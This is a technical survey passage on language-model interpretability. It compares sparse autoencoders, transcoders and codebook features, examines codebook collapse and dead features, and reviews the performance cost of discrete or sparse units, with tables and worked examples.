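Researchers have fitted post-hoc dictionaries to far larger models than any they have fine-tuned to use codebook features. Goodfire, an interpretability company, released SAEs for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*) and two for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters (*Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*). R1 has more than 1,600 times as many parameters as the largest model that Tamkin and colleagues fitted with codebooks.

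Some developers also publish dictionaries for their own models. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with both SAEs and transcoders. Most of these dictionaries have about 16,000 or 256,000 features, and the widest SAEs, at four layers of each model, have about a million. Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes of data to produce them, but the same team wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had given lower priority to fundamental research on tools such as SAEs.

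The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides TopK SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses openly released transcoders for Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1 8B, as well as cross-layer transcoders for two models of about one and two billion parameters.

The dictionaries fitted to a model can have more parameters in total than the model itself. Qwen3.5-27B has 64 layers and a residual stream of 5,120 numbers, and each of its SAEs has 81,920 features. The encoder and decoder for one layer have 2 × 5,120 × 81,920 parameters, or about 839 million. The SAEs for all 64 layers have about 54 billion, twice as many as the model.

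With k = 100, the choice of active features in such an SAE can carry up to 1,107 bits per token. Storing their strengths at 16 bits each adds 1,600 bits, so more than half of this SAE's capacity lies in the strengths, which a codebook's on-or-off codes do not have. A codebook's capacity limits what the model can pass on, but the SAE's total of about 2,700 bits does not, because adding the error back restores the rest of the activation.

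### Discrete codes for a frozen model

After a model is trained, Yu and colleagues fit a codebook of 400 codes to the activations of its last layer and give each token exactly one code. They call the method Vector Quantized Latent Concepts (VQLC). They interpret a code by looking at the words assigned to it. On a collection of news articles, the words assigned to one code included "Everton", "Arsenal" and "Chelsea", and those assigned to another included "clinical", "cancer" and "vaccine".

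One code out of 400 carries less than 9 bits of information, so this description is much coarser than an SAE's. If a token is about football and is also part of a complaint, it can only get a code for football, one for complaints, or one for the combination if that exists. An SAE could represent the two properties with two features.

Yu and colleagues designed VQLC mainly as an alternative to clustering, which sorts activations into groups of similar ones, that would use fewer computing resources. For 500,000 tokens, VQLC took about 9 minutes and 2.5 gigabytes of memory. K-means, a fast clustering method, took about 7 minutes and 17.5 gigabytes, and hierarchical clustering needed 229 gigabytes for only 200,000 tokens. When the researchers removed each method's concepts from the activations, removing VQLC's changed the model's confidence most in 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, though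 sometimes by very little.

The same four researchers had earlier introduced CLVQ-VAE in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*. It resembles a transcoder that spans several layers, including their attention. An encoder slightly adjusts a lower layer's activations, a codebook replaces each one with one of 400 codes, and a small transformer predicts a higher layer's activations. In the 12-layer models BERT and RoBERTa, the method predicts layer 12's activations from layer 8's.

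The small transformer receives the unquantized activations as well as the codes, so good predictions don't show that the codes contain the relevant information. When the researchers trained a version without this extra input, its codes were more alike in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, and removing a code had less effect in seven. The extra input may help the codes specialize, but it means CLVQ-VAE has no strict bottleneck. With an SAE, a researcher can at least compute the part of the activations it leaves unexplained and measure its size.

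### CLVQ-VAE against sparse autoencoders

Garg and colleagues, who developed CLVQ-VAE, compared it with SAEs on four models and three tasks: judging whether film reviews are positive, detecting toxic comments, and sorting news into four categories. For every text, they proceeded as follows:

1. They found the token that contributed most to the model's prediction.
2. They looked up that token's code, c.
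3. They took the vector x that represents the whole text at the lower layer and removed the code's direction from it, which leaves x − (x·c / ‖c‖²) c.
4. They gave the result to a probe that they had trained on the unedited vectors, and checked whether it still found the right class.

For the SAEs, the researchers removed the directions of the token's ten strongest features instead. The table gives the probe's accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs for the codebooks and SAEs. They counted lower accuracy as better. A "single-layer" version reconstructs the same layer instead of predicting a higher one.

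| Task and model | Before removal | CLVQ-VAE | Single-layer codebook | Cross-layer SAE | Single-layer SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, RoBERTa | 87.8 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 43.6 | 22.2 |
| Film reviews, BERT | 82.5 | 53.1 | 76.2 | 46.6 | 73.7 |
| Film reviews, Llama-2-7B | 90.5 | 78.5 | 80.3 | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| Film reviews, Qwen2.5-3B | 87.3 | 61.1 | 61.4 | 87.3 | 86.3 |
| Toxic comments, RoBERTa | 91.2 | 61.3 | 90.2 | 91.7 | 91.9 |
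| Toxic comments, BERT | 90.0 | 73.7 | 80.8 | 83.4 | 90.0 |
| Toxic comments, Llama-2-7B | 84.3 | 79.3 | 76.2 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| Toxic comments, Qwen2.5-3B | 83.1 | 58.1 | 59.2 | 84.6 | 84.6 |
| News, RoBERTa | 72.8 | 9.9 | 10.1 | 32.8 | 13.3 |
| News, BERT | 74.6 | 64.9 | 67.1 | 33.4 | 26.6 |
| News, Llama-2-7B | 89.0 | 87.6 | 87.4 | 90.0 | 89.9 |
| News, Qwen2.5-3B | 88.8 | 75.4 | 71.6 | 89.9 | 89.4 |

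By this measure, CLVQ-VAE did better than the cross-layer SAE in 10 of 12 cases. The exceptions were BERT on film reviews and BERT on news. CLVQ-VAE had the best result of all the methods, meaning the lowest accuracy, in five cases, and hierarchical clustering, which is not in the table, was best in three. On Llama and Qwen, removing SAE features had almost no effect.

Garg and colleagues call this a test of faithfulness, but they never put the edited vector back into the language model, so the test measures only how an edit affects a separate probe.

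The lowest scores are also misleading. If the edit had erased everything the probe used to tell positive from negative reviews, accuracy would have fallen to about 50%. At 5.9%, the probe is wrong so often that reversing its answers would give 94.1% accuracy, higher than before the edit. The cross-layer SAE's 43.6% is much closer to the 50% expected from erasure.

A reversal like this can happen because the choice of code depends on the review's class. In RoBERTa, the word "entertainment" in a negative review went mainly to a code that gets 91% of its tokens from negative reviews, while in a positive review it went to a code that gets 97% of its tokens from positive ones. The edit therefore removes different vectors from negative and positive reviews.

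Suppose the probe calls a review positive whenever the second of two numbers is above zero. Let a positive review be (5, 1) and its code (5, 2). Removing the code's direction from the review leaves about (0.34, −0.86), which the probe calls negative. By symmetry, the probe calls a negative review at (5, −1) with the code (5, −2) positive after the same removal. The probe gets both reviews wrong because the codes were more extreme than the reviews.

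If we instead judge each method by how close it brings the probe to chance (50% for the two-way tasks and 25% for news), CLVQ-VAE still beats the cross-layer SAE in 9 of 12 cases. But by this measure the SAE does better with RoBERTa on film reviews and news, and the two methods nearly tie with BERT on film reviews.

The two removals are also not equivalent because a code stands for a token's entire activation, including whatever all activations have in common. For RoBERTa on news, the codes pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.906. Removing a code that the token did not have lowered accuracy from 72.8% to 28.6%, about 70% of the drop caused by removing the token's own code. On film reviews, the proportion was about 32%. Removing the token's own code still lowered accuracy more than removing other codes in eight of the nine cases the researchers checked,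 so part of the effect is specific to that code.

SAE features, by contrast, mostly describe how an activation differs from the average, because the SAE's offsets can account for the average. Removing ten features takes away more directions than removing one code, but it can leave the average in place. The researchers also used the features' encoder vectors, because a cross-layer SAE's decoder vectors belong to the higher layer. Jørgensen and Hansen caution that encoder vectors are suited to detecting features but may not represent them cleanly, so removing these vectors may leave much of a feature behind.

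The SAEs may also have been at a disadvantage because they had too little training data. They had between 24,576 and 65,536 features, but Garg and colleagues trained them on activations from only 9,000 to 16,000 texts per task. For comparison, a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary is trained on about 200 million activations in its first 50,000 steps alone. The researchers also tried a second SAE design on Llama and Qwen, and only Qwen's accuracy on toxic comments fell substantially, by 16%. But they trained it on the same activations, so this result doesn't rule out a shortage of data.

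Garg and colleagues also tested whether the codes were understandable. Four language models rated, from 1 to 3, how well each method's concepts explained a prediction. CLVQ-VAE averaged 1.89 and the cross-layer SAE 1.80, a small difference given that the ratings had a standard deviation of almost 0.9. In a separate study, 14 people looked at word clouds for 19 film reviews and guessed the model's verdict. They were right 78% of the time with CLVQ-VAE's codes and 54% with clusters. This second study did not include SAE features, so it doesn't show whether people find codes easier to understand than SAE features.

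VQLC's comparison with SAEs, described earlier, avoids some of these problems because it used public SAEs from Qwen-Scope and Gemma Scope 2 and measured the language model's own confidence. But the direction that Yu and colleagues removed for an SAE feature was the average activation of all tokens for which that feature was the strongest, not the feature's own direction. They also tested the features more directly by setting the strongest ones to zero and decoding the result. The table gives the change in confidence.

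| Task and model | VQLC code | Strongest SAE feature | Five strongest SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, Qwen3.5-2B | 0.444 | 0.030 | 0.207 |
| Toxic comments, Qwen3.5-2B | 0.304 | 0.103 | 0.327 |
| Film reviews, Qwen3.5-2B | 0.296 | 0.043 | 0.062 |
| News, Gemma-3-4B | 0.180 | 0.197 | 0.229 |
| Toxic comments, Gemma-3-4B | 0.130 | 0.039 | 0.024 |
| Film reviews, Gemma-3-4B | 0.029 | 0.012 | 0.013 |

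The code had the larger effect in four cases, and the five SAE features did in the other two. Yu and colleagues do not mention adding the reconstruction error back in this test. If they left it out, some of the change attributed to the features comes from imperfect reconstruction. A larger effect also does not necessarily mean a better unit. Removing a code that summarizes a whole activation should have a larger effect than removing a feature that describes one property, even if the feature is more precise.

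## Keeping units from going unused

A large set of units is only useful if most of them ever activate. Training often leaves many units that never or almost never do, which researchers call dead units. Codebooks can have a severe form of this problem, called codebook collapse, in which a few codes account for nearly all activations by the end of training. Sparse dictionaries also have dead features, though partly for different reasons.

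### How codes fall out of use

A VQ-VAE updates only the codes it selects, but each training step also changes the encoder's output for every input. In *Beyond Stationarity*, Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026) argue that this change in outputs is the root cause of codebook collapse.

Suppose the encoder's output is 0 for input A and 3 for input B, and the codes are 0 and 4, so A selects code 0 and B selects code 4. If the next few training steps contain only inputs like A, they might shift all the encoder's outputs down by 3. A's code follows A's output to −3, while the other code gets no updates and stays at 4. B's output is now 0, which is closer to −3 than to 4, so B switches to A's code. No input selects code 4 any more, so it gets no further updates.

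*NSVQ* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this movement encoder drift and describes how it can reinforce itself. With fewer codes in use, the encoder's outputs are further from their nearest codes, which makes the straight-through gradients less accurate. The gradient error is roughly H(e − z), where e is the code, z the encoder's output and H the curvature of the loss. In the earlier example with the loss (y − 0.3)², H is 2, e is 0 and z is 0.4, so the copied gradient is −0.6 instead of 0.2, an error of −0.8. Larger errors can make the encoder move more erratically, which leaves more codes unused.

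To test this account, the researchers trained image autoencoders with the encoder's learning rate multiplied by factors from 0.1 to 10. At higher rates, the encoder drifted more, its outputs switched codes more often, and most codes fell out of use. When they added two protections for idle codes, drift and switching still increased with the learning rate, but code use hardly changed. Drift therefore seems to do harm mainly when the codes can't keep up with it. In another experiment, they trained an autoencoder without a codebook, placed codes at the centres of clusters in its outputs, and then switched on quantization. Code use still fell, so poor starting positions can't fully explain why codes go unused.

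*Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) traces collapse to a mismatch between the positions of the codes and those of the encoder's outputs. In a test, the researchers drew codes at random from one disc and outputs from another. When the discs were far apart, only 2% of codes were the nearest code to at least one output. When the discs coincided, all of them were. This fits the drift account, since drift can cause such a mismatch.

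The same loop could occur in codebook features, because fine-tuning changes the layers before each codebook while only the k selected codes get gradients. This is an inference, since the drift experiments used image autoencoders.

### Two measures of code use

The simplest measure is the share of codes that become active at least once on a test set. It doesn't distinguish a code that is active constantly from one that is active once. A second measure, the effective number of codes, takes frequency into account. If pᵢ is the proportion of selections that go to code i, the effective number is

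exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

which is the exponential of the entropy of code use, also known as perplexity. It equals the size of the codebook when use is perfectly even and 1 when a single code gets every selection.

| How often a codebook selects its ten codes | Share in use | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| All ten equally often | 100% | 10 |
| Five equally often, five never | 50% | 5 |
| One 58% of the time, the other nine equally often | 100% | 5.0 |
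| One 99.1% of the time, the other nine 0.1% each | 100% | 1.07 |

The last codebook has collapsed almost completely, even though all its codes are in use. The second and third codebooks have the same effective number of codes, but one of them has five dead codes and the other has none. Fang and colleagues therefore report both the effective number of codes and the number of dead codes.

When several codes are active at once, the effective number has to be judged against a higher baseline. With k = 8, no code can account for more than one eighth of the selections, so the effective number is at least 8. It would be exactly 8 if the same eight codes were selected equally for every token, in which case the selections would carry no information.

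### Code use in language models

Tamkin and colleagues counted the active codes in their state-machine model, which has k = 1 and 10,000 codes in every codebook. The test set had 10,240 sequences of 128 digits.

| Layer | Head 0 | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | MLP block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 45 | 41 | 49 | 11 |
| 1 | 293 | 367 | 657 | 460 | 1,027 |
| 2 | 1,482 | 3,071 | 1,103 | 1,499 | 943 |
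| 3 | 690 | 282 | 315 | 1,233 | 247 |

Only 13,855 of the 200,000 codes, about 7%, were active. Some parts of the model probably have few active codes because they need few. The attention heads and MLP block of each layer run in parallel in this model, so the first MLP block receives only the current digit. It needs about ten codes for the ten digits, and its 11 active codes mostly respond to individual digits. The MLP blocks in layers 1 and 2 have enough active codes to give one to each of the 100 states and 686 state-and-digit pairs.

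Starting with fewer codes still gave lower accuracy than starting with more than the model needed. Tamkin and colleagues conclude that dead codes may have some role in training. A larger set may help because it gives each activation a better chance of having a suitable code nearby, even if most of the set is never useful. If so, the number of dead codes at the end is a poor guide to how large the codebook should have been at the start.

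The uneven code use in the TinyStories model roughly follows a power law, as word frequencies do in ordinary text. If 10,000 codes had frequencies proportional to 1/rank, the usual rule for words, their effective number would be only about 740. Uneven use may therefore reflect the language rather than a fault in training, since some properties of text are much more common than others.

### Remedies for codebook collapse

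Most remedies either help the selected codes keep up with the encoder or make sure that other codes move too. Moving-average updates do the former. Instead of taking a gradient step, training moves each selected code part of the way to the average of the vectors that selected it:

c ← αc + (1 − α) × average

Initialising the codes at the centres of k-means clusters in the encoder's outputs helps only to some extent. Idle codes still don't move, so they can go unused if the outputs drift away from them. Tamkin and colleagues found no benefit from this initialisation in their language models.

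Resets directly replace codes that are rarely selected. In *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?*, Reyhanian and Wiskott (2026) counted how often each code was selected over the last ten batches and replaced any code whose count was below a threshold with an average of recent encoder outputs. A threshold of 2 worked best among those from 1 to 5. Resets lowered the reconstruction error of their image models, and shortening each code from 64 numbers to 16 while adding more codes lowered it further.

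Fang and colleagues compared several of these methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their own method adds a loss that compares the average and spread of the codes with those of the encoder's outputs. This loss adjusts all the codes and no other part of the network.

| Method | Share in use, 16,384 codes | Effective number | Share in use, 100,000 codes | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
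| Plain VQ-VAE | 2.5% | 361 | 0.4% | 337 |
| Moving-average updates | 14.5% | 1,862 | 3.0% | 2,170 |
| Resets | 22.2% | 1,466 | 4.1% | 1,710 |
| Matching average and spread | 100% | 15,539 | 100% | 93,265 |

For the plain VQ-VAE, a codebook six times as large did not increase the effective number of codes. Resets kept more codes in use than moving averages did, but their effective number was lower, so many of the codes they brought back were rarely active. With 100,000 codes, resets also made the quantization step take about 16 times as long as in the plain version. At the smaller codebook size, matching the average and spread gave an effective number 43 times that of the plain method but reduced the reconstruction loss by only 18%.

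A limited number of codes can cover a low-dimensional space more easily than a high-dimensional one, so one method projects each vector down to a few numbers before finding the nearest code. A related method normalizes the vectors to a fixed length, so that codes can't fall out of use merely because their length is wrong. Codebook features already ignore length because they select codes by cosine similarity, but most codes in the state-machine model were still inactive.

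SimVQ makes the codes share parameters. It keeps an initial codebook C fixed and learns a matrix W, so the actual codes are the rows of CW. Suppose two rows of C are (1, 0) and (1, 1). The first code is then the first row of W, and the second is the sum of the first two rows. An update to the first row moves both codes by the same amount, even if only the first code was selected. In *Beyond Stationarity*, Lu and colleagues argue that a single matrix may not be able to move every code to its best position. They replace it with a small transformer, which gave slightly better images than SimVQ with 8,912 codes.

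*NSVQ* keeps the codes separate but also pulls the unselected ones toward each encoder output, with closer codes pulled more strongly. The codebook still passes on only the nearest code. In an ImageNet test with 65,536 codes, this raised the share in use from 1.4% to 99.1%, and resets raised it to 100%. The full method freezes the encoder once it has settled, which stops drift, and continues to train the codes and decoder.

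Another approach selects a code at random, with closer codes more likely. For example, if the probability is proportional to exp(−d), where d is the squared distance, and there are only two codes, with d = 1 and d = 2, their probabilities are 73% and 27%. This lets more codes receive gradients, and training can gradually reduce the randomness. According to Fang and colleagues, such methods still leave many codes unused when the codebook is large.

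Finite scalar quantization (FSQ) avoids the problem by using fixed codes instead of learning them. It reduces each vector to a few numbers and rounds each number to one of a few fixed levels. With two numbers and the levels −1, 0 and 1, there are nine possible codes, and (0.9, −0.2) becomes (1, 0). Six numbers, three with eight levels and three with five, give 64,000 codes. Because the codes don't move, none can fall behind during training. But neighbouring codes share most of their levels, so anyone interpreting them would also have to consider whether individual levels carry the meaning rather than whole codes.

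Lu and colleagues report these results on ImageNet in *NSVQ*. The last column is rFID, which measures how much the rebuilt images differ statistically from the originals, so lower is better.

| Method | Codes | Share in use | rFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain codebook | 65,536 | 1.4% | 3.74 |
| Moving-average updates | 65,536 | 4.5% | 3.23 |
| Projected codes of 128 numbers | 65,536 | 1.4% | 5.33 |
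| Projected codes of 8 numbers | 65,536 | 100% | 2.63 |
| FSQ | 64,000 | 100% | 2.80 |
| SimVQ | 65,536 | 100% | 2.39 |
| NSVQ | 65,536 | 100% | 2.10 |

The results depend heavily on the data and the size of the codebook. Moving-average updates kept only 4.5% of codes in use here but 100% in *Beyond Stationarity*, which used only images of faces and at most 8,912 codes. Low-dimensional codes were all in use here, but only 34% were in a test on faces with 8,912 codes of three numbers each.

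All these comparisons measure how well a network reconstructs images, not whether its codes are easier to interpret. An image autoencoder also has one codebook and selects one code per position, whereas a language model with codebook features may have hundreds of codebooks, each with several active codes. A remedy that works for images might therefore have a different effect in a language model, where it may be appropriate for some codes to be used more than others.

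### Dead features in sparse dictionaries

An SAE's target activations do not drift because the language model is frozen. Features can still die, since a feature that is never active gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) traces many of these deaths to conditions before training starts. If the average activation is far from zero, features that point away from it have negative strengths on every token, and ReLU sets them to zero. For example, if activations vary by about 1 around (10, 0), a feature with direction (−1, 0) has a strength near −10 for all of them. Other features have positive strengths but never reach the top k. A feature with negative strengths can recover only as training slowly moves the SAE's offset toward the average.

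This helps explain why the same training method can work on one model and fail on another. With identical settings, including auxiliary losses to prevent dead features, almost no features died in SAEs for the language model GPT-2, but 72% died in SAEs for AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures.

Resampling gives dead features a new direction. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) sets out the steps:

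1. Pick a random activation for each dead feature.
2. Compute the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.
3. Rescale this error to length 1 and make it the feature's decoder direction.
4. Set the feature's encoder vector to 0.1 times this direction, and its offset to zero.

In the earlier worked example, the reconstruction error was (0, −0.32, 0.24), which has length 0.4. Resampling from it would create a feature with the direction the dictionary lacked, (0, −0.8, 0.6). Codebook resets use whole encoder outputs instead of errors, because a code selected alone has to represent the entire vector.

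*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) picks the activation with the largest error in the current batch instead of a random one, and stops resampling when more than 80% of features are dead.

The more common remedy now is an auxiliary loss, which gives dead features a gradient at every step. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes a version for transcoders. The active features leave an error e. Training uses the highest-scoring dead features to compute a reconstruction ê of that error, and adds a loss proportional to ‖e − ê‖². This trains the dead features to reconstruct what the active ones leave out. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) uses up to 256 dead features at a time and weights this loss by 1/32. At the checkpoints it reports, none of its SAEs had more than 3 dead features out of 16,384.

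*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) shows that the auxiliary loss greatly reduces the number of dead features. Without it, 61–83% of features were dead in SAEs for three layers of Qwen3-8B, and 54–69% in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. In the paper's main experiments, which used the loss, at most 1% were dead. Scoring features by cosine similarity without the loss reduced the dead share to 0.1% or less for Gemma, but only to 28–72% for Qwen.

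SAEs usually have more dead features when fewer features (k) are active per input. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) fitted SAEs with 9,216 features to the vectors that a Gemini model produces for medical texts. Without an auxiliary loss, 4% of features were dead at k = 256, 14% at k = 128 and 29% at k = 64. The auxiliary loss reduced the share at k = 64 to 0.4% on average, though the three training runs varied widely.

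The number of dead features also depends on how long a feature must be inactive before it counts as dead. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data, found that some features counted as dead at high sparsity despite the auxiliary loss. These features did activate occasionally, but the gaps between activations were longer than the window used to detect dead features during training.

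### Dead neurons in a sparse transformer

Korznikov and colleagues' sparse transformer is a useful comparison because its units are built in and trained with the rest of the model. Every 1,000 training steps, they gave new random weights to any neuron active on fewer than 5 in a million tokens. After training, they counted a neuron as dead if it was active on fewer than 1 in a million.

With 8,192 neurons per layer and k = 8, 3.5% of neurons were dead. Doubling the width at the same k gave the widest and sparsest model trained, and 22.9% of its neurons were dead. Raising k to 16 at that width lowered the share to 15.7%. The experiments used the narrower model because it was the sparsest with an acceptable number of dead neurons. The wider k = 8 model still had more live neurons, about 12,600 per layer against 7,900.

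| Units | Setting | Dead |
|---|---|---|
| Codes | State-machine model, 10,000 per codebook, k = 1 | 69–99.9% |
| Neurons | Sparse transformer, 8,192 per layer, k = 8 | 3.5% |
| Neurons | Sparse transformer, 16,384 per layer, k = 8 | 22.9% |
| SAE features | Qwen3-8B, no auxiliary loss | 61–83% |
| SAE features | Gemini text vectors, k = 64, no auxiliary loss | 29.4% |
| SAE features | Gemini text vectors, k = 64, auxiliary loss | 0.4% |
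| SAE features | AlphaFold3, auxiliary losses | 72% |

Few units go unused in the sparse transformer, which suggests that built-in units need not collapse. But the figures for codes and neurons are not directly comparable, because a model has far more to represent in children's stories than in a machine with 100 states.

### How code use affects interpretation

Collapse can harm interpretability more than it harms the model's predictions. Suppose a codebook with k = 8 has 10,000 codes, but only 500 are alive. Its capacity falls from 91 bits per token to about 56, which still lets the network pass on a lot of information by combining the remaining codes. But the average live code is now active on 1.6% of tokens instead of 0.08%. Unless the text contains only a few common properties, many of these codes will have to represent several things each.

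Full use of the codebook doesn't guarantee clear codes either. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (Fang, Mou and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions, a codebook with the lowest possible reconstruction error uses all its codes, but a codebook can use all its codes and still have a high error. For example, suppose four activations lie at (0, 0), (0, 1), (10, 0) and (10, 1), the corners of a long rectangle. The two on the left belong together, as do the two on the right. Codes at (0, 0.5) and (10, 0.5) separate these pairs, with an average squared error of 0.25. Codes at (5, 0) and (5, 1) are also used equally often, but each combines a left corner with a right corner, and the error is 25. Further training on these four points would not correct this, because each code is already at the average of the activations assigned to it.

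Forcing all codes to be used equally often could also split one meaning among many of them. If a word makes up 5% of all tokens and each of 10,000 codes must be active equally often with k = 1, that word needs 500 codes. The splits might follow real differences in how the word is used, or they might be arbitrary, and somebody looking for the word would have to find all 500 codes. None of the image studies tests for this splitting.

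Codes can be shared even when others are idle. In the state-machine model, some codes in the later layers each stood for several states although thousands of others were inactive. States that shared a code tended to have similar predictions for the next digit, so the network may have merged them because predicting that digit no longer required distinguishing them.

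## Measuring what the constraint costs in performance

A network that has to compute through a few readable units usually predicts text less well than an unrestricted one. The most direct measure of the difference is the rise in next-token loss, but the result depends on the baseline. Tamkin and colleagues added codebooks to the attention heads of a pretrained model and trained it for 100,000 more steps on the children's stories in TinyStories, reaching a loss of 1.66. A copy fine-tuned on the same stories without codebooks reached 1.57, so the codebooks raised the loss by 0.09. The original pretrained model had a loss of 1.82, but comparing against it would be misleading because it hadn't had the extra training on the stories.

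The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token, so when the loss rises by d, the geometric mean of p falls by a factor of e^d. A rise of 0.09 lowers it by about 9%. It is hard to say whether that is a lot, so researchers also estimate how small an ordinary model could be, or how little computation its pretraining could use, and still have the same loss. The loss does not account for slower generation or extra training.

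### Codebooks in language models

On WikiText-103, Tamkin and colleagues compared several codebook versions of their 410-million-parameter model with ordinary models fine-tuned on the same articles.

| Model | Loss | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 410 million parameters | 2.41 | 50.5% |
| Ordinary, 160 million parameters | 2.72 | 46.8% |
| Attention codebooks, k = 8 | 2.74 | 46.7% |
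| Attention codebooks, k = 64 | 2.55 | 48.4% |
| MLP codebooks, k = 100 | 3.03 | 42.5% |
| Grouped MLP codebooks, 16 groups with k = 64 | 2.57 | 48.5% |

The main version, with k = 8, gives the correct token 28% less probability on average than the ordinary model does. It performs about as well as the ordinary 160-million-parameter model but has about four times as many parameters, including 246 million in its codebooks.

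Raising k to 64 recovers more than half of the lost performance. It also raises the capacity of each codebook from 91 to 555 bits per token and the number of active codes in the whole model from 3,072 to 24,576, which leaves many more codes to interpret.

MLP codebooks with k = 100 left the loss on TinyStories unchanged at 1.57 but raised it by 0.62 on WikiText. The TinyStories model has one layer and the WikiText model has 24, so errors from early codebooks may have accumulated in the larger model. Whatever the reason, a negligible effect on loss in a very small model is a poor guide to the effect in a larger one. One of the two main WikiText versions has codebooks on its attention heads and the other has them on its MLP blocks, so neither measures the loss when everything the layers add to the residual stream passes through codes.

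Codebooks also slow the model down because it has to compare every activation with thousands of codes. Tamkin and colleagues measured speed with and without FAISS, a software library that speeds up this kind of search.

| | 70 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 57.5 tokens per second | 14.8 tokens per second |
| Codebooks with FAISS | 37.4 (35% slower) | 7.2 (51% slower) |
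| Codebooks without FAISS | 27.9 (51% slower) | 4.6 (69% slower) |

In the larger model, comparing activations with codes takes about 246 million multiplications per token. The other parts of the model take roughly 400 million, so the extra arithmetic would explain a slowdown of about 40%. The rest of the slowdown probably comes from selecting the top codes in 384 separate codebooks and moving the data around, which better software could reduce.

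The extra training was modest. The 20,000 steps on WikiText covered about 490 million tokens, and no experiment used more than four GPUs. Starting from a pretrained model was important, though. Accuracy on WikiText was only 38.5% when Tamkin and colleagues started from random weights.

### Codebooks in the state-machine model

The state machine shows that a small rise in loss can accompany a large change in behaviour. The last column of this table gives the share of the model's generated moves that the machine allows.

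| Codebooks | Loss | Next-digit accuracy | Valid moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.179 | 46.36% | 96.77% |
| Attention only, k = 1 | 1.180 | 46.33% | 96.39% |
| Attention and MLP, k = 1 | 1.269 | 45.27% | 63.65% |
| Attention and MLP, k = 4 | 1.204 | 46.04% | 76.32% |
| Attention and MLP, k = 16 | 1.183 | 46.32% | 91.53% |
| Attention and MLP, k = 128 | 1.178 | 46.38% | 95.82% |

With k = 1 on both attention heads and MLP blocks, accuracy falls by about one percentage point, but more than a third of the model's moves break the rules. Most of the loss is unavoidable because each move is a choice among ten equally likely successors, which gives an average loss of at least ln 10 ≈ 2.30, or about 1.15 for each of the move's two digits. The ordinary model is about 0.03 above this minimum and the k = 1 model about 0.12 above it, a fourfold difference that is hard to see in the raw losses. Ordinary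 text is also partly unpredictable, so a small rise in a language model's loss might hide a similar problem.

Tamkin and colleagues chose the k = 1 model with codebooks everywhere for close study, so their clearest evidence that codes stand for known states comes from the version that performs worst. Adding codebooks only to attention barely reduces performance, but the codes for states are in the MLP blocks.

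### Training the model or only its codebooks

In one set of experiments, Tamkin and colleagues compared built-in and post-hoc codes directly by keeping the codebooks on the attention heads and changing which parts of the model they trained.

| What they trained | TinyStories accuracy | State machine, valid moves | WikiText accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and codebooks together | 57.91% | 96.39% | 46.16% |
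| Codebooks only, to predict the next token | 47.08% | 58.48% | 31.22% |
| Codebooks only, to reconstruct activations | 51.73% | 43.44% | 28.35% |

The last row is closest to ordinary post-hoc fitting. Its accuracy on WikiText is 18 percentage points below that of the model trained with its codebooks. The later layers of a frozen model were trained on activations with many fine gradations, and they can't adjust when they receive sums of eight fixed vectors instead.

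Fine-tuning on the text may account for part of the difference. On TinyStories, the pretrained model without codebooks had an accuracy of 56.2%, three percentage points below the ordinary fine-tuned copy. The ranking of the two frozen versions also reverses on TinyStories, where codes trained to reconstruct activations did better than codes trained to predict the next token. The next-token version could in principle have learned the same codes, so its lower score suggests that its training settings were poor. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not tune each version exhaustively.

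The result also applies only to on-or-off codes that replace the output of every attention head. Researchers usually fit SAEs whose features vary in strength and insert them at one place at a time, which disturbs a frozen model much less.

### Wide layers with few active neurons

The MLP blocks in Korznikov and colleagues' sparse transformer differ from ordinary ones in a single step. If x is the block's input, V_in its first matrix and V_out its second, the block computes

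MLP(x) = V_out TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

where TopK selects neurons in the same way as a TopK SAE selects features. To measure the cost, they trained 35 models with different block widths and values of k. The width M is the number of neurons divided by the size of the residual stream, which was 256. It ranged from 1 to 64, and k was 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited. The final loss roughly followed

L = 1.696 × M^−0.038 × k^−0.015

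Reducing k from 64 to 8 at the same width multiplies the loss by 8^0.015, or about 1.03. Widening the block by a factor w divides the loss by w^0.038, so a block with k = 8 needs about 8^(0.015/0.038) ≈ 2.3 times as many neurons to match the loss of one with k = 64.

This estimate is rough, since w ranges from 1.9 to 3 across the confidence intervals for the two exponents. For the model they studied most closely, with M = 32 and k = 8, the formula predicts a loss of 1.44, but the measured loss was 1.466. That error is more than half the predicted effect of going from k = 64 to k = 8.

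The performance penalty is also larger compared with an ordinary block than with one where k = 64. The sparse model with M = 32 had about the same loss as an ordinary model with M = 4, so it needed eight times as many neurons. Only eight of its 8,192 neurons affect the output for any one token, but the block has to compute all of them to find the largest eight. Even if it skips the inactive neurons in the second matrix, it does about four times as much arithmetic as the ordinary block.

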